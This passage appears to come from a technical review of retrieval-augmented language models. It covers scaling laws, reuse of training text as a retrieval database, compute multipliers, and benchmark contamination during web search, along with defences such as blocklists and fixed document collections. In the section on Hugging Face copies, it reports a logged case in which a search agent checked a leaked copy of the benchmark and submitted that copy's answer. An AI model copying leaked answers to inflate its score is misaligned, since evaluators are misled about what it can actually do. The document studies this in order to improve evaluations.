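The first three terms are an ordinary scaling law for a model without retrieval. The last is the retrieval gain, which is zero when there is no database. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less training per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On HellaSwag, δ was 1.295, so a model with a tenth of the parameters would gain about 20 times as much if s and r stayed the same. On CommonsenseQA, δ was −0.433, so the larger model would gain 2.7 times as much as the smaller one.

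The formula predicted results left out of the fit with an average error of 6.3%, compared with 9.2% for a version without the retrieval term. It is less informative about very small databases. The fitted value of η was the highest allowed on every benchmark, so the data do not show at what size a database starts to help. A database with one token per model parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain.

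The formula has no term for reuse, and its main pattern can reverse with a different measure. When Singh and colleagues fitted the error rate on the six multiple-choice benchmarks instead of perplexity, both exponents became negative on all six, so larger and more heavily trained models gained more. The 72 to 92% figure is also for perplexity and may not hold for accuracy.

### Unchecked test leakage

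Singh and colleagues do not report removing benchmark questions from the pretraining data or from either kind of database. They read some of the retrieved passages for three benchmarks, but this was to find out why retrieval helped or failed and was not a systematic search for copies of the questions. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the search mostly returned pages of little use, such as worksheets, forum posts and product listings.

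A screen of another pretraining corpus gives some idea of what such a search might find. *FLUX* (2026) reports running decon, the tool used for Olmo 3, on about 62 million documents with 60 billion tokens. Decon matched 243 documents to 517 items from nine benchmarks, five of which Singh and colleagues also used. *FLUX* describes this rate, about one document in 255,000, as negligible. That is reasonable for pretraining, but for a retrieval database the share of test items with a match matters more than the share of documents, because a search engine will tend to pick out the matching documents when their question comes up.

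Leakage could make reusing training text for retrieval look more effective than it is. The seen and unseen databases came from the same corpus, so they probably contained leaked questions at similar rates. Suppose that, without leakage, retrieval lowers perplexity by 3 points with the seen database and 5 with the unseen one, so reuse keeps 60% of the gain. If leakage adds 2 points to each, the measured gains are 5 and 7, and reuse appears to keep 71%.

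Near-duplicates could have a similar effect without involving any test text. If a page in the unseen database has a reprint in the pretraining data, the model has effectively seen it, and the measured novelty premium would be too small. Both problems inflate the reuse share, so 72 to 92% is more likely too high than too low for this kind of text.

### Reuse as a compute multiplier

The gain can also be expressed as how much more pretraining would have achieved the same score. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured it this way in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, using five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, far larger than those of Singh and colleagues. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training sources also served as the retrieval database and held about 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles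 and mathematics. A search selected 100 documents for each question, and a second model reranked them.

To compute the multiplier, Fang and colleagues first fitted a curve to the accuracy of the five models without retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects:

y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ x − log₁₀ (2.48 × 10²²))))

Here y is accuracy and x is pretraining compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The curve starts at 25%, the score from guessing among four answers, and cannot exceed 94.07%, the estimated maximum score given the errors in the test. The next step is to find the x at which the curve reaches a model's accuracy with retrieval, and divide that x by the compute used to train the model.

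The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.63% with retrieval. The curve reaches 60.63% at 2.98 × 10²² operations, so the multiplier is 5.28.

| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 |
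| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 |

The average is 4.86. Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes more effective with scale at first, but less effective at larger scales. They take the initial rise as a sign that retrieval benefits from better base models.

The average multiplier is more reliable than the trend across models. The method compares a point on the fitted curve with a model's real training compute, so a model that happens to score above or below the curve gets a distorted multiplier. Without retrieval, the 12.6-billion-parameter model scored about two points above the curve and the largest model about one point below. Replacing the real compute with the compute at which the curve matches each model's accuracy without retrieval changes the five multipliers to 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. The average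 is still about 5, but the initial rise disappears and the decline levels off. The largest model's multiplier also relies on extrapolating the curve to nearly three times the largest compute tested.

The multiplier includes only pretraining compute. Embedding 1.2 trillion tokens with the 600-million-parameter embedding model would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, by the approximation Singh and colleagues use for their own compute. That is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute, but only 0.2% of the largest's. Searching, reranking and reading the documents take more compute for every question.

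### How much of the multiplier is reuse

The multipliers include any benefit from new text as well as from reuse, because the smaller models could search far more text than they had trained on. The 6.4-billion-parameter model had trained on about 8% of the web pages in the database. Fang and colleagues also built smaller databases by sampling from each source as much text as the model had seen. On MMLU and Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller databases performed about as well as the full one.

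A random sample of the right size is not the text the model trained on, so for the smallest model Fang and colleagues also built a database from the exact training data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Database for the smallest model | MMLU | Math-500 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 59.0 | 32.0 | 35.5 |
| Exact training data | 58.6 | 26.8 | 33.9 |

Fang and colleagues ran this test to check that a random sample was a fair substitute, but it also compares unseen text with seen text. Most of the random sample's web pages were new to the model, and the two databases were the same size. Accuracy on MMLU was 48.7% without retrieval. Retrieving from the random sample raised it by 10.3 points, and retrieving from the exact training data raised it by 9.9 points, or 96% as much. This agrees well with the OLMo 2 results, although it comes from a single model, and the random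 sample included a larger share of familiar text from the smaller sources. Fang and colleagues suggest that chance or contamination may explain the wider gap on Math-500.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, depends heavily on Wikipedia. The two smallest models had trained on only part of Wikipedia, and databases the size of that part helped them less than the full one. This is probably because any small database lacks many of the pages with the answers, rather than because the full one adds new information, since the random sample was hardly better than the exact training data.

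Results also varied between individual MMLU subjects. For the smallest model, full retrieval raised accuracy in high-school physics by 16.9 points, while retrieval from the smaller sample raised it by only 5.7. In world religions, the sample did slightly better than the full database (19.6 points against 18.5). Each of these comparisons rests on few questions. The average multiplier was higher for science and technology (6.16) than for the humanities (2.52), which is surprising if retrieval mainly helps a model recall facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may also give the model room for additional processing. Retrieving irrelevant passages of the same length could test this.

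### Decontaminating a database of training text

Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500 in their data. They counted a match when a document shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a Math-500 problem, and they removed each matching document entirely. Shorter runs caused too many false matches, partly because their tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

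With the filtered database, MMLU accuracy stayed close to the unfiltered result. Math-500 accuracy fell more, but retrieval still helped considerably. The published multipliers appear to use the unfiltered database, so multipliers for the filtered database are probably slightly lower. Fang and colleagues did not filter for SimpleQA because the task requires finding a page that states the answer.

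A page may contain a question without its solution, so a match does not prove that an answer leaked. Like other n-gram filters, this one misses very short questions and rewordings. More importantly, the filter covered only the retrieved text. The models had already trained on the unfiltered corpus, so the baseline may have memorised some of the questions, which would make the remaining retrieval gain look smaller.

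A change in accuracy after filtering is an imperfect measure of leakage. When Lyu and colleagues decontaminated their databases, scores fell slightly on MMLU and two other benchmarks but rose slightly on the science test GPQA and substantially on MATH. The researchers suspect that passages repeating the wording of a question can disrupt the model's step-by-step reasoning.

### Varying reuse and test overlap together

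An evaluator can separate the effects of reuse and leakage by varying them independently. The evaluator splits a corpus into two halves of the same size and composition, keeping near-duplicates together, and trains a model on one half. The model then searches either the half it trained on or the other half, with text that matches the test either kept or removed. This table gives invented retrieval gains in nats per token.

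| Database | Test overlap kept | Test overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Not seen in training | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The comparisons identify different things:

- With test overlap removed, the gain from the seen database (0.08) is the access benefit.
- The additional gain from the unseen database (0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02) is the novelty premium.
- Removing test overlap lowers the gain by 0.11 for the seen database and 0.12 for the unseen one. This is the contribution of matching text, which includes any legitimate sources the filter removed.
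- The difference between those two figures (0.01) shows how much less a matching passage helps when the model has already trained on it.

Reusing the training text for retrieval keeps 80% of the gain when test overlap is removed and 86% when it is left in, so a study that didn't filter out the overlap would overstate the benefit of reuse here.

Ideally, the evaluator would also remove test text from the training half and train a second model for the right-hand column. Filtering only the databases takes less compute, but the original model has still been trained on the test text. It would also help to train a model on the other half of the corpus. Each half would then be seen by one model and unseen by the other, so the evaluator would not mistake a difference in quality between the halves for a novelty premium.

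No study discussed here fills all four cells with comparable databases. The next table shows which ones they cover.

| Study | Seen, overlap kept | Seen, overlap removed | Unseen, overlap kept | Unseen, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Approximately, for the largest model | Approximately, for the smallest model | Approximately, for the smallest model |
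| kNN-LM studies | Yes | Yes | Approximately | No |

Fang and colleagues filtered only the full database, so their entries are approximate. The largest model had trained on most of that database and the smallest on little of it, so comparing the two filtered cells would also mean comparing models of very different sizes.

For kNN-LM, the two seen cells come from the WikiText-103 tests with and without shared passages. The unseen cell comes from a different experiment, in which Khandelwal and colleagues let a model search far more text than it had trained on.

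An earlier comparison of seen and unseen text shows why both rows should use the same model. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) briefly fine-tuned a model on the texts most similar to each test text, drawn from a database built from the Pile, then reset its weights. GPT-Neo had trained on the whole Pile, while GPT-2 had trained on similar web pages but not on the Pile's GitHub code. The improvements were large on unseen text such as code and more moderate on familiar web text. However, code is also more repetitive than web text, and the models differed in more than their training data. The database excluded the Pile's validation and test sets, yet about 4% of the validation texts that Hardt and Sun sampled had a near-exact match in it.

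Results for models with undisclosed training data fit neither row. Retrieval still lowered Llama 2's perplexity under the strictest filter Shao and colleagues tried, but nobody outside Meta can determine how much of that improvement came from reuse. Fang and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7% with retrieval and reranking, and the same uncertainty applies to that gain.

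Singh and colleagues could fill their two missing cells, at least approximately, with little extra work by filtering both kinds of database and retesting their existing models. That would show whether the 72 to 92% still holds without leaked answers in the databases.

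## Web search during evaluation

An evaluator can remove test text from a fixed database, but not from the live web. Many evaluations now test search agents, language models that write their own search queries, open some of the results and keep searching until they have an answer. The evaluator can't inspect the search engine's index, and the index changes constantly, so a page with the answers may appear at any time. Filtering the retrieved pages, as in MassiveDS, is also difficult because commercial agents often return only an answer and a list of links.

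Benchmark developers usually publish their questions and answers so that others can repeat the test. They often post them on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Some developers restrict access to registered users, but any of those users can upload an open copy. Papers and blogs also reproduce sample questions, and exam questions may be on revision sites before anyone puts them in a benchmark.

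Suppose a benchmark question is "What day did the ferry terminal close for repairs?" An agent searches for that wording and finds a copy of the benchmark that lists the answer, "Friday". Opening the page adds its text to the model's input, so the model only has to copy the answer. The question is meant to test whether the agent can find and interpret the port authority's notice, which gives the same answer.

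### Copies on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies in the logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity. They ran the agents on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They counted an attempt as contaminated if the URL of any retrieved page contained "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name, such as "hle". The table gives the share of contaminated attempts.

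| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Han and colleagues summarise this as about 3% of questions, which is much more accurate for HLE than for SimpleQA. The check is also crude, since it would count a Hugging Face page about athletes ("athlete" contains "hle") and misses copies on every other site. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools could not read the dataset previews.

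The logs contain clear cases of copying. In one, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in a copy of HLE and submitted the copy's answer instead. On HLE, this agent's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The second run also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, where comparing contaminated questions with the rest had shown none.

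The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If the 15% is a difference in percentage points, a 15-point drop on 3.4% of questions lowers the HLE score by about half a point. This could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but it is less than the 2.2-point gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which Han and colleagues give as an example of a narrow lead.

To look for leaks elsewhere, they restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but stayed well above those without search. The drop could come from losing access to copies on other sites or to useful newer pages. Perplexity's date filter can miss pages that lack a date.

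### Leaked answers in medical benchmarks

A web address does not show whether the page contained the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore examined the pages themselves. (This is a different group from the developers of InstructRetro.) They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and intermediate steps are visible, on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three types of leakage:

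- Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or question bank. They detected it by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
- Question-context leakage occurs when the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. They measured the longest run of text shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
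- Explicit answer leakage occurs when the agent retrieves both the question and the answer. A language model judged whether it had. On one benchmark with human labels, this method found 83% of the leaked answers and made no false accusations.

Metadata leakage was common but was not consistently associated with higher scores. Retrieving the question without its answer did not consistently help either. Retrieving an explicit answer had a much larger effect, as the table shows. The last two columns compare the agent's accuracy at the step where the answer leaked with its accuracy one step later.

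| Benchmark | Questions | Share with a leaked answer | Accuracy at the leak | Accuracy one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

These jumps exaggerate the benefit, because Wang and colleagues count a step as wrong if the agent has not yet proposed an answer. Some figures also rest on very few cases, such as five for HLE. In a separate analysis that followed each search over time, a leaked answer made the agent 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to reach its first correct answer at any given step, depending on the benchmark.

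The paper's main estimate is that leakage inflates performance by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the scores on all questions in the HLE subset (24.8%) and on those without metadata leakage (20.8%). But only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, and those three can add at most 2 points to the score.

Leaked answers may have added between 2.5 and 5.5 points to the agent's score of 87% on MedMCQA. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the 507 questions with leaked answers. Without the leaks, it might have scored 85% on them, as it did on the other questions, or only 72%, its score on the whole benchmark with search turned off. This range is rough because it comes from comparing different questions, not runs with and without the leaking pages.

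A high leakage rate can also have little effect on accuracy. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added little. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, opened no such page for these questions, but its leakage rate on PubMedQA was 78%. That figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark's questions come from PubMed abstracts, and a model taking the test normally receives the abstract anyway.

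### One answer or every token

These results measure accuracy, so their size can't be compared directly with the perplexity results for kNN-LM and RETRO. A single retrieved answer can determine whether a question is marked correct, whereas perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a web page consists of the line "Terminal closes Friday". If the test question asks for the day, this page can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the test is to predict the whole ferry report of about 800 tokens, the page might lower the loss on "Friday" from 3.0 to 0.1 nats. This lowers the average loss per token by less than 0.004 nats and perplexity by about 0.4%.

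Accuracy also limits how much a leak can add. If a share f of the questions have leaked answers, and the model would have answered a share a of those correctly anyway, then

largest possible rise in accuracy = f × (1 − a)

A 3.4% leak can therefore raise a score by at most 3.4 points. A perplexity test has no such limit, and in the invented test set with 5% leaked tokens, the copies more than tripled the measured gain from retrieval.

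### Blocklists

In a question-answering test, an evaluator can read the log for each question and correct the score. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic first blocked all of Hugging Face, several homework sites and individual posts on X and Hacker News. Another model then reviewed every transcript for leaked answers, and staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked the answers incorrect where they confirmed a leak.

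An improved check later found three more leaks on HLE, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. It also found 11 in a test where several copies of the model worked together on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long searches for obscure facts. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that five of 11 flagged answers remained correct. Marking every leaked question wrong, as Anthropic did for its single-agent scores, can therefore make a score too low.

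A blocklist works only for leaks that someone has already found, and it removes useful pages along with the copies. Benchmark developers also add canary strings, unique markers that help others keep a dataset out of training data. These don't reliably identify copies. Han and colleagues found that some users had removed the markers before uploading the data.

### A fixed set of documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with 100,195 saved documents. Chen and colleagues gave o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and searching for missing evidence. To make the search harder, Chen and colleagues added pages that Google returned for parts of each question. They kept the 830 questions that had enough evidence.

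Because the documents don't change, an evaluator can check them once for leaked answers and repeat a test under the same conditions. Researchers can also assess the quality of the search separately from that of the model. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong embedding search. It correctly answered 59.9% with Google, whose method and index they could not control.

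The main drawback is that the collection is less realistic than the web. Each question has an average of about six supporting documents, which together make up roughly 5% of the collection, a far larger share than on the web. Chen and colleagues also dropped about a third of the original questions, many because o3 or the annotators could not find enough evidence, and the remaining ones may be easier to research. They acknowledge that using o3 may have biased the collection towards pages it finds easily. A newer version, which *CORE* (2026) uses, replaces the collection with ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents built independently of the benchmark. Searching ClimbMix is closer to searching the real web, but it has too many documents for people to check by hand.

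A fixed collection also doesn't stop a model from using answers stored in its weights. Without search, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions and o3 answered 20%, while the other models scored below 8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp.

### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six newer models on BrowseComp without tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest, answering 44.5% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, so its accuracy on a single attempt would be lower. The paper attributes such scores mainly to broad knowledge of the world, which can supply an answer even if the question never leaked. The experiment cannot separate that knowledge from memorisation of test questions.

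The researchers then let the models search the BrowseComp-Plus corpus after removing all the supporting documents. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, and the average for six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents guess an answer and use search mainly to confirm it. But a model may also have good reason to withhold a guess if it finds no support for it.

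To make memory less useful, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each with at least one clue from the previous 90 days. They chose obscure events from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes. Reviewers discarded a question if they could find older evidence for all of its recent clues, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores ranged from 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results for individual models show drops of 14 to 36. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 placing last of 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. However, with only 335 questions, sampling error alone is about 5 points in either direction, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

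People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not much harder in general. They may still be harder for agents, for example if search engines index obscure new pages poorly. The drop therefore does not measure how much of the BrowseComp score came from memory.

Recent questions also lose their advantage quickly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, a month after *LiveBrowseComp* appeared, so it may already have learned the facts being tested. The dataset is also on Hugging Face, where others can copy it as they copied HLE. Regular new editions would help, but each one requires new questions and reviewers, and scores from different editions are not directly comparable. The researchers keep old editions so that others can repeat the test, but the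 web will have changed since the questions were written.
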